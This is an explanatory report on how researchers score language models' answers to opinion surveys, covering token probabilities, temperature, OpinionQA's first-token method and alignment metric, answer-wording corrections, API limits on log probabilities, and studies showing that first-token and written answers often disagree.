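# What a language model's survey answer measures: token probabilities, sampled responses and refusals

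## How a survey question is put to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving them pollsters' questionnaires, on subjects from abortion to automation, and reporting which groups or countries their answers resembled. The interest was partly practical. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that people ask these systems subjective questions and that the replies can shape what those people believe.

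A person answers a survey question by ticking a box, but a language model outputs probabilities and text. A researcher has to decide which of these to count as the model's answer before reporting a result.

### Probabilities, text and the settings in between

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything that comes before, it assigns to each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and, to keep the arithmetic small, a vocabulary of only four words. The network first computes a score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

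p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the score of word i, the sum runs over all words j in the vocabulary, and τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is 1, "all" has a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%.

To turn these next-token probabilities into text, the program chooses one token by some rule, adds it to the context, computes the probabilities for the next position, and repeats until the reply ends. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, here "all". Jurafsky and Martin note that it produces exactly the same string every time if the model and context are identical. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100 and "that" in about eight. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. Lowering it shifts probability toward the most likely tokens until sampling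 is almost the same as greedy decoding, and raising it evens out the probabilities until all tokens are about equally likely.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 32% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 27% | 26% | 24% | 23% |

If the answer labels A, B, C and D replace the four words, the same model with the same scores would answer A in 44% of runs at temperature 1, 95% at temperature 0.1 and 100% under greedy decoding. A model's near-unanimous answers to a survey question may therefore reflect little more than the temperature setting.

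Developers first train a model to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a poll question, it may continue with an answer or with another poll question. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. This report calls the result an "instruction-tuned model". Jurafsky and Martin describe the aim of the last stage as making the model helpful and less harmful. In their example of a training pair, one response refuses to explain embezzlement and the other gives the first step of a plan for it. A model can therefore learn to decline or stay neutral at this stage, and this may carry over to questions about politics.

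Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. This makes it harder to read an answer from token probabilities, because the first token after the question belongs to the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a "minimal" setting that runs GPT-5 with few or no reasoning tokens; the default reasoning effort is medium.

Some companies have also stopped giving users access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities), accepts no custom temperature and does not let users switch reasoning off. The restriction on log probabilities predates GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, although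 GPT-5.1 still returned some. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A researcher using GPT-6 Astra can do little except ask the question repeatedly and collect the written answers. Researchers who run openly available models on their own machines still have access to all the probabilities and settings.

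### What a closed question does for people

A closed question offers a fixed list of options, and each respondent picks one. The individual pick is of little interest to a pollster. What counts is how the picks divide across a sample, because with a well-chosen sample these shares estimate the shares in the whole population. Santurkar and colleagues write the calculation as

D(q) = Σ w(h) F(h, q)

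where F(h, q) is the option that person h chose on question q, w(h) is the weight of that person, and the weights add up to one. The weights correct for a lopsided sample. If people under 30 make up a tenth of the respondents but a fifth of the population, each of their answers has to count double. D(q) is the opinion distribution, that is, the share of the weighted answers that falls on each option.

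For American opinion, researchers usually use the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel polls, which typically contain about a hundred questions and draw answers from thousands of people across the country. For comparisons between countries, they commonly use the World Values Survey, which asks national samples around the world a shared set of questions about religion, family, politics and similar matters. Both are convenient because experts have already chosen the topics and worked on the wording, the multiple-choice format fits easily into a prompt, and human answers are available for comparison.

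Survey designers make everyone choose from the same list of answers because open answers from thousands of people are hard to analyse. This format was designed for many respondents who each answer once. A language model is a single system that can answer the same question ten thousand times, and researchers disagree over whether to treat it as one respondent or as a whole sample.

### From the prompt to the published claim

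Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question about guns. It has four options running from "A great deal" to "Not at all", with "Refused" as a fifth. Researchers make at least five decisions to get from this question to a sentence in a published paper.

Whoever writes the prompt must decide whether the options carry letters or numbers, what order they appear in, and whether the text before the question describes a person for the model to imitate. The other questions asked alongside it also make a difference. In *QSTN*, a paper on a software package for giving questionnaires to models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements: each question in a fresh conversation, the questions one after another in the same conversation, and all of them together in a single prompt. They used 16 questions from the American National Election Studies that ask how warmly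 a person feels towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten models answered three times in the role of each of 7,530 real respondents, giving more than ten million answers in total.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the comparison, the average gap between the simulated and real distributions within demographic groups was 14.7 points with fresh conversations and 13.6 with a single prompt. Using a single prompt also reduced the gap for the very small Llama-3.2-1B, from 27.5 points to 18.2, but increased it for Gemma-3-4B, from 16.4 to 17.6. No one arrangement is therefore best for every model, and a study that used only one could not have shown this. For the largest model, the error on individual respondents hardly changed (17.9 points against 17.7), so the size of the effect also depends on whether the researcher measures error for individuals or for groups.

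The researcher must next decide what counts as the answer. Kreutner and colleagues group the methods into three families. The researcher can read the probabilities of the answer options directly. She can restrict the model to permitted answers, through instructions or through software that blocks everything else. Or she can let the model write freely and have a person or another program classify the text afterwards.

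Suppose a researcher lets the model write its answer and collects 100 replies to the question about guns. (The figures are invented.) The model chooses "A great deal" in 55 replies, the next option down in 20 and the one after that in 5. In the other 20, it says the matter is controversial and chooses no option. If the researcher counts those 20, "A great deal" gets 55%. If she drops them as missing data, it gets 69%. If she records only the most frequent answer, because a survey respondent gives only one, it gets 100%. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they depend on how she treats non-answers and aggregates the replies. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which method she used.

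To compare a model's answers with people's, the researcher has to choose a population (all Americans, say, or Democrats, or people over 65) and a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers. Some common measures ignore the order of the options. If every human respondent had answered "A great deal", such a measure would put a model that always answered "A fair amount" as far from them as one that always answered "Not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose a measure that takes the order into account.

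"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" averages its results over many questions and reports that, on most topics, the models tested agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. This result depends on decisions about prompts, labels, non-answers and the measure of distance, though people who repeat it may not mention them.

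### Reliability and construct validity

In the social sciences, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when somebody repeats it or changes its incidental details. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain it with the example of measuring a person's height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus some error, because the ruler tilts or its marks are coarse. If these errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But if the readings differ by several inches from one day to the next, something is wrong with the procedure. Perhaps the person wore shoes on some days and not on others.

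Some errors remain however often a measurement is repeated. Jacobs and Wallach also mention heights on dating websites, which both men and women overstate, men more often and by more. Averaging a million such reports would give a very stable but wrong figure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same theory to language models used as judges, treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity.

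Under greedy decoding, a language model should give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. This agreement follows from the decoding rule and does not show that the answer is reliable, because the model might still answer differently if the order of the options were reversed. A useful test of reliability varies features of the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as option order.

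Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what researchers say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers often use income in its place. Income is related to socioeconomic status, but an artist with a large fortune and small earnings would score far too low, even if her income were recorded without error.

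The term "construct validity" became established with Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They argued that the question of construct validity arises whenever there is no accepted measure of the quality being tested, and that the researcher must then gather several kinds of evidence. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. The case for anxiety is stronger if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career plans, which would be related to the scores if the test measured ambition.

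Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people that test performance reflects. The evidence that a set of questions measures, say, attitudes to authority was collected from people, and it does not transfer to a language model just because the model can answer the questions. Getting the same result from a second questionnaire does not help much. Jacobs and Wallach warn against checking one weakly validated measure against another, because two scores that both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will tend to agree and share the same error. Two multiple-choice polls in the same format, given to the same model, may also agree because they share a flaw. These problems do not make the scores worthless, since validity is a matter of degree, but researchers need to state what the scores are supposed to measure.

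### Three things a researcher may want to know

One possible aim of the survey is to find out what the model will say to users, which was Santurkar and colleagues' initial concern. For this purpose, the relevant measure is the model's written reply under conditions like those in which people use the product. Refusals belong in the results because users receive them too. Such a score should be judged by how well it predicts replies in ordinary conversations, where users rarely give a chatbot five lettered options to choose from.

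A second aim is to find out what the model has learned about people's opinions. Kreutner and colleagues work mainly on this problem by simulating survey responses, which are judged by how well they match human data. A refusal is then only a gap in the data. A good match does not show what the model's own views are. A model that can reproduce the answers of both very liberal and very conservative Americans has learned something about both groups, but it would be odd to conclude that it shares the views of both.

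The third aim, to establish whether the model has stable values, requires the strongest evidence. Santurkar and colleagues do not go this far. They use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but state in a footnote that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the humans involved in their design. Research that goes further could start from Cronbach and Meehl's way of describing an attribute, which is that whoever has it will, in a certain situation, act in a certain way with a certain probability. If a model values equality, that should show in its answers when the question is reworded, and also in its advice and choices outside a questionnaire, so a single set of survey answers cannot establish that it holds this value.

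The same model can easily give different results on the three aims, so a single score may not serve for all of them. For example, a model might decline to take a side on abortion whenever a user asks, yet estimate to within two points how Americans divide on the question. It would count as silent on the first aim and well informed on the second, and there would be almost no evidence on the third.

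## Scoring an answer from next-token probabilities

Santurkar and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the reply, instead of having the models write out answers. This method is called first-token scoring. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe it as the canonical way to estimate a model's opinion distribution.

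### The OpinionQA procedure

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel polls, conducted from 2017 to 2021. They kept Pew's wording where they could. Because a model would see each question alone, they rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones and dropped those whose wording depended on an earlier answer. They then tested four base models and five instruction-tuned models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All nine models are older than GPT-4, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still used.

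One question concerns how much more needs to be done to ensure equal rights for all Americans. The options are "A lot", "A little", "Nothing at all" and "Refused", which become A to D in the prompt. The researchers take the log probabilities of the option letters from the company's interface, ignore every other token, and turn each log probability lp back into a probability by exponentiation. They then set the refusal option aside and divide each remaining probability by their sum, so that the shares add up to one:

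D(o) = exp(lp(o)) / Σ exp(lp(j))

Here o is one option, and the sum runs over all options j except the refusal. The refusal gets a ratio of its own, because "Refused" has no place on a scale from "A lot" to "Nothing at all":

r = exp(lp(R)) / Σ exp(lp(k))

R is the refusal option, and this time the sum runs over all the options, R included.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the question about equal rights (the figures are invented):

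| Next token | Probability | What the procedure reports |
|---|---|---|
| A (A lot) | 0.12 | 60% |
| B (A little) | 0.06 | 30% |
| C (Nothing at all) | 0.02 | 10% |
| D (Refused) | 0.01 | 4.8%, as a separate figure |
| All other tokens | 0.79 | nothing |

The probabilities of the first three options add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The refusal share is 0.01 divided by 0.21, or about 5%. Both calculations leave out the 79% of the probability that lay on none of the options. A model with 0.57 on A, 0.285 on B, 0.095 on C and 0.0475 on D would have the same reported result, even though almost all of its probability lay on the options.

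The 79% might be on a line break, the first word of a sentence that goes on to pick an option, or the "I" of "I don't take sides on this". The procedure treats these cases alike, although the difference matters a good deal. Even the 0.12 on A may not all represent choices of option A, because a reply that begins "A little" may also start with the token "A".

Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability fell on the answer options, which they call a necessary sanity check. They found at least 30% on average, and notably more for the instruction-tuned models. An average of 30% leaves 70% on other tokens, and individual questions can fall well below that average.

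The companies' interfaces also returned only the most probable tokens, 100 from OpenAI and 10 from AI21 Labs. If an option letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the lowest probability on the list or the total probability left over, whichever was smaller. This value is an upper bound on the option's true probability, so it can make the option's share of the result too large. If C is missing in the example, the lowest probability on the list is 0.02, and 0.05 is left over, then C receives 0.02 and the result is 60/30/10. If C's true probability were 0.001, the result should have been 66/33/1.

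### From two distributions to one score

To compare a model with the public, or with one of 60 demographic groups, Santurkar and colleagues calculate what they call alignment:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

Q is the set of questions, |Q| is the number of questions, and the sum runs over each question q. N is the number of options, excluding the refusal. WD is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move along the scale. This distance is at most N − 1, so the score lies between 0 (opposite ends of the scale) and 1 (a perfect match).

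Suppose the public splits 30/40/30 across options A, B and C on equal rights, and the model splits 60/30/10. Matching them with the least work means moving 10% of the model's answers from A to B, which is one step, and 20% from A to C, which is two. The total work is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Dividing by N − 1, which is 2 for three options, gives 0.25, so the alignment on this question is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

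The measure takes the order of the options into account by counting the steps between them. In the earlier example, where every respondent chose "A great deal" from four options, a model that always answers "A fair amount" gets 0.67 and one that always answers "Not at all" gets 0. Total variation, a common alternative, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It would give both models the same score. However, the ordinal measure assumes that all the steps are equally long. Options such as "Neither good nor bad" also need a place on the scale, and Santurkar and colleagues put them at the midpoint of the others.

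Confident models score lower than one might expect. Suppose the public divides 40/30/20/10 over four options. A model that spreads its probability evenly, as if it knew nothing about the subject, gets an alignment of 0.83, while a model that puts all its probability on the public's most common answer gets 0.67. A low score can therefore result from concentrated answers rather than unusual opinions, so it is worth checking how concentrated the model's answers are first.

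### What the nine models scored

Even the least typical of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models did worse than its base models. On similarity to politically moderate respondents, for example, the highest score (0.822) went to ada, a base model with only 350 million parameters, and the lowest (0.705) to text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model. Ada is unlikely to have represented moderate opinion more accurately. Part of the gap probably comes from the penalty for concentrated answers, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of the probability on one option.

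Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether the model's answers had collapsed onto the most common view of some group. They applied a temperature of 0.001 to each group's human answers, which puts nearly all the probability on the group's most common answer, and compared the models with both the real and the sharpened distributions on contentious topics. The answers of text-davinci-003 seemed to converge on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. If the researchers had compared only the most common answers, they would have judged the model highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers no longer showed the disagreements among Democrats.

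The base models came closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. But the tuned model text-davinci-003 was less aligned with liberals than the base model davinci was (0.721 against 0.774). It counts as liberal-leaning because its alignment with conservatives was lower still (0.683, against 0.773 for davinci). All the models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

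Persona prompts moved most models only somewhat closer to the groups they were asked to answer as, and the gaps between well and badly represented groups remained. The researchers tested this on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, and for each question counted whichever of three prompts worked best. The models' lean also varied by topic, and on religion even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best.

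### Scoring the words of an option

Using letters is only one way to read an answer from probabilities. A researcher can also score the full text of each option by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = Π P(y(j) | x, y(1), …, y(j−1))

Here x is the prompt and y(j) is the j-th token of the option y. This method works even with a base model that does not reliably answer with a letter. But every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, so long options tend to score lower. An option of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.25, while one of five tokens with 0.7 each scores 0.17. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the log probabilities over the tokens, which gives the longer option the higher score in this example. Averaging can also favor long options too much. In "Neither good nor bad for society", an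 option from one of Pew's questions, the last word is nearly certain given the words before it, and each such predictable token raises the average.

A less visible problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option can score higher. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" when the option reads "U.S. of A.". In a poll, "Not too much" shares its probability with "not much",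 "a little" and "hardly any", while "Yes" has fewer common alternatives.

Holtzman and colleagues propose to divide the probability of each option by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:", without the question:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | neutral text)

An option that is rare in any context then no longer suffers for its rarity. They compared this correction with other rules on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. With the largest GPT-3 model it came first or tied for first on 62.5% of them, but the best rule varied, as four of the sets show:

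| Correct answers, largest GPT-3 model | Raw probability | Average per token | Holtzman correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The model and the questions are the same in each row, so the scoring rule alone changes the result by up to 25 points. With exam questions, a researcher can check which rule gives more correct answers, but opinion polls have no correct answers and so offer no comparable test for choosing a rule.

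The correction also suits polls badly because it can favor an answer the model rarely gives. Suppose one option has a probability of 0.30 after the question and 0.10 without it, and another has 0.02 and 0.001. The corrected scores are 3 and 20, so the second option wins, although the model would write it far less often. These scores are ratios and can exceed one, so they are not shares of responses. They may help to show which answer's probability the question raises most, but they do not estimate how often a user would see each answer.

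### Getting the probability onto the options

Letters avoid most of the competition between wordings because each option has a single short label, but how well they work depends on whether the model follows the format. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* by adding up the probability on the listed options. In the equal-rights example, that total is 0.21 if "Refused" counts as an option. They gave six models exam questions in three formats: the question alone, the question with the options in a sentence, and the question with lettered options. With lettered options and one worked example in the prompt, the total was close to 100% for all six models. The two strongest, both instruction-tuned, needed no example. A total as low as 0.21 is therefore often avoidable, and a researcher who finds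 one should check the prompt before interpreting the answers.

A high total probability on the answer options does not show that the answers are good. On one large exam collection, showing the models the options *without the question* raised the average total from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised the total by only about three more points, but raised accuracy by about 12. Most of the gain in probability therefore came from seeing which strings were available. Two of the base models even gave fewer correct answers when the options were in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend lettered options without Holtzman's correction for instruction-tuned models, and the correction with no options in the prompt for base models. Santurkar and colleagues used lettered options for both kinds, so some of the difference they found between base and tuned models may come from the format, though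 the exam results can't be used to tell how much.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that other wordings cannot change the winner if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", 0.10 is left over and the gap is 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" wins regardless of what the remaining 0.10 stands for. But a poll also needs accurate shares, which this condition does not guarantee. The reported split would be 61/39, but if the missing 0.10 all belonged to other words for a puddle, the true split would be 55/45. In the equal-rights example, even the winner is uncertain because the gap between A and B is only 0.06.

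Another remedy is to supply the beginning of the reply. The exam prompts of Wiegreffe and colleagues end in "Answer:" or "The correct answer is:", after which a letter or an option is the natural continuation. With an openly available chat model, a researcher can also place words such as "My answer is" at the start of the model's own turn. This can move most of the stray probability onto the options, but the score then becomes the probability of a letter given an opening that the model may hardly ever have produced itself. A model that would have declined to answer in 95 conversations out of 100 can appear to favor one option strongly after such a prefix. "The correct answer is" fits opinion questions particularly badly because it implies that they have a correct answer.

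### The case for probabilities, and where it stops

One request returns the whole probability distribution over the letters, whereas estimating a share of 60% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 370 sampled written answers. The probabilities also show unlikely but non-negligible options that a small sample would miss.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what models have learned about English. One is to directly compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to put the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to report on its own predictions, and the model may do this badly even when the predictions are sound. In tests of word prediction, plausibility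 and grammar on six models, direct measurement nearly always did best, and the two methods agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Levy's comparison mostly counts against OpinionQA's scoring method. In one of their grammar tests, they showed the model two sentences numbered 1 and 2, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2". They classed this as prompting, and it generally did worse than comparing the probabilities of the sentences themselves. First-token scoring of a poll has the same form, since it also uses the probability of a reply to a question.

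The true equivalent of their direct method would be to compare the probabilities a model assigns to "The country needs to do much more for equal rights" and to a sentence that states the opposite. Length and competing wordings would again be a problem. The result would also reflect what people write more than how the model replies to a user. Holtzman and colleagues caution that language models capture what people are likely to write on websites, which is different from what is plausible.

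Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models at the time. Meister and colleagues later tested several such models and found their probabilities badly calibrated. In the simplest test, they told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads and had it simulate a flip. The probability of the token for heads should have equalled the stated chance but was far off.

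They then had models simulate demographic groups' answers to questions about politics, national values and books, and measured the total variation between the simulated and real answers, where lower is better. Dividing the probability equally among the options gives 0.363. The token probabilities of all three models did worse than that baseline, with 0.455 for GPT-3.5, 0.495 for Llama 3 70B and 0.550 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did far better (0.229) when it wrote out the percentages as text, which suggests that it had the information but its token probabilities did not reflect it.

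Part of the problem is overconfidence, which temperature scaling can reduce by applying a temperature τ to the finished probabilities. At a τ of 5, a 99/1 split becomes 71/29. Scaling brought GPT-4 down to 0.273 and GPT-3.5 to 0.296, but Llama 3 70B only to 0.469. It never changes which option ranks first, so it cannot help where the model favours the wrong one. If researchers choose τ to fit human answers, a good fit to those answers is also no longer independent evidence that the model resembles people.

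These results are stronger evidence against using token probabilities to describe what groups of people think than against using them to describe the model. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to A, it will begin its reply with A in about 99 runs out of 100 at temperature 1, however poorly that matches any public's answers. But in instruction-tuned models, the first token often disagrees with the rest of the written reply. A model may also favour a letter because of its place in the list.

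### Which commercial models still return them

Access to token probabilities has narrowed since OpinionQA. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This kind of change first affects scoring the full text of an option, which requires the probability of each of its tokens, including unlikely ones. A list of the most probable tokens is usually enough to score letters.

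For OpenAI's models other than GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log probabilities, the rules are a patchwork. The official reference page, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, warns that support for settings differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models. The details come mostly from developers' own tests on OpenAI's forum:

- In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the 20 most probable tokens works with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that does not reason before it answers.
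- In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread of January 2026, a user obtains log probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. The list comes back empty as soon as he or she also forces the reply into a fixed format.
- According to a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.3's chat version rejects the request with an error message.

Single users' reports can go out of date within weeks, so anyone planning a study should test the exact model version first.

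Anthropic offers an interface for programs written for OpenAI's models, but its documentation lists the request for log probabilities as "ignored". Anthropic notes that most unsupported settings produce no error, so a script for first-token scoring may run on Claude without an error and return no probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reports that Google's equivalent interface for Gemini rejected the request with Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. A reply on the same forum confirms that the compatible interface did not yet support the request, but this does not show what Google's own interface returns.

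## Why first-token probabilities and written answers disagree

First-token scoring takes the most probable option letter as the answer, even when the model would have written something else. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) let models finish their replies and checked whether the written answer matched that option. The mismatch rate, the share of questions on which it did not match, was 66.2% for one model.

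### How often the two differ

Wang and colleagues asked six openly available instruction-tuned models from 2023 to answer 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other three were Mistral's models, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct and the larger Mixtral. Each model answered every question with the options in ten random orders, using greedy decoding.

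The researchers also tested four versions of the instruction. In the loosest, they asked the model to select one of the listed options. In a stricter version, they added that it should give only a single letter, and in the strictest, they told it to start its answer with a single letter. In the fourth, they instead showed the format with a dummy question that had the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C".

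For first-token scoring, the researchers took the option letter with the highest probability, counting "Refused" as one of the options. To read the written answers, they first searched for a letter followed by a full stop, but this identified only 55% of the answers correctly. They then labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a small language model on most of them to identify the answers. It was right on 99% of the remaining replies, so its errors are too rare to explain why first-token and written answers disagree in tens of percent of cases.

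In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter instructions reduced the rate for every model except the second version of Mistral 7B, but not to zero. The example format produced more mismatches than the strictest instruction in five of the six models.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the answers changed when the options changed places, using entropy. It is zero if a model gives the same answer in all ten orders, and it rises as the answers spread over more options. (With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two answers gives 1.)

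| Entropy over ten option orders | Loosest: first token | Loosest: text | Strictest: first token | Strictest: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B, version 1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, version 2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

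The Llama models' written answers varied less than their first-token answers, and much less in the two smaller models. The strictest instruction narrowed the gap, mainly by making the first-token answers vary less. Mixtral was the exception, with first-token answers that varied less than its written ones. One possible reason is that written answers allow more outcomes than a list of letters. Some replies from the Mistral models, for example, named two options at once.

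Low entropy is not always a good sign, because a model that declines a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B declined about half of the questions, which probably helps explain why its written answers look more consistent than those of the more capable Mixtral.

### Where the disagreement comes from

A reply can begin in many ways and still end in a choice. The probability that the finished reply chooses option a is therefore a sum over all possible first tokens t:

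P(a) = Σ P(t) P(a | t)

P(t) is the probability of the first token, and P(a | t) is the probability that a reply with that beginning goes on to choose a. First-token scoring keeps only the terms in which t is itself an option letter, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a question has two options and a model behaves as follows (the figures are invented):

| First token | Probability | How the reply continues |
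|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | chooses A |
| B | 0.01 | chooses B |
| Sure | 0.90 | chooses A in 20% of cases, B in 80% |
| I | 0.07 | declines to answer |

First-token scoring gives 67% for A and 33% for B, but the finished replies would choose A in 20% of cases, choose B in 73% and decline in 7%. First-token scoring gets the wrong winner because it uses only the 3% of first-token probability that falls on A or B, and most of that 3% is on A.

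Tuned models often begin replies with conversational openings like "Sure". In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model was asked how American colleges and universities compare with those of other developed countries. The instruction asked for a single letter, but the reply began "Sure!" and gave "C. Above average" only after another clause. First-token scoring uses the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position, where this reply had "Sure" instead of a letter.

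A response can also begin with formatting. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, found that Llama 2 models always begin with a token for a space, and that Google's Gemma 7B usually begins by repeating the word "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the scores slightly more robust, but still less robust than the text answers. Some of the mismatch in the Llama models may therefore come from reading one token too early.

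First-token scoring also misses refusals written in prose. When asked for its view of the European Union, one model replied that it had no personal opinions. The first token of that reply was "I", which is not one of the answer options. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes a procedure that discards every token except those for "yes" and "no". If a reply begins "As an AI model I cannot", the procedure drops "As" and calculates a yes-or-no answer from the remaining probabilities. A poll scored by option letters also records an opinion where a user would have received none, unless the letter for "Refused" ranks highest.

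A third cause is copying from the prompt. When the example format ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave C as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The options were in random order, so C was no more likely than any other letter to stand for a particular opinion. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. Changing the example to "Answer: A/B/C" shifted both the first-token and the written answers toward A and B.

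This is a problem for the worked example that Wiegreffe and colleagues used to raise the total probability of the options. On an opinion question, the model may favor whichever letter the researcher uses in the example. The options can then have a high total probability even if the model's answer mostly reflects the example.

Refusals account for much of the mismatch, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time. Even if every refusal caused a mismatch, about 15 points of the model's 66.2% mismatch rate would remain unexplained. For Llama 2 70B with the example format, refusals contributed only a little, and copying is the more likely cause. On exam questions, Gemma 7B rarely answered outside the listed options, yet its mismatch rate was 56.8%.

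### A check with right answers

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, to see how the mismatch affects questions with right answers. Guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Correct, from text | Correct, from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B, version 2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
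| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B, version 1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

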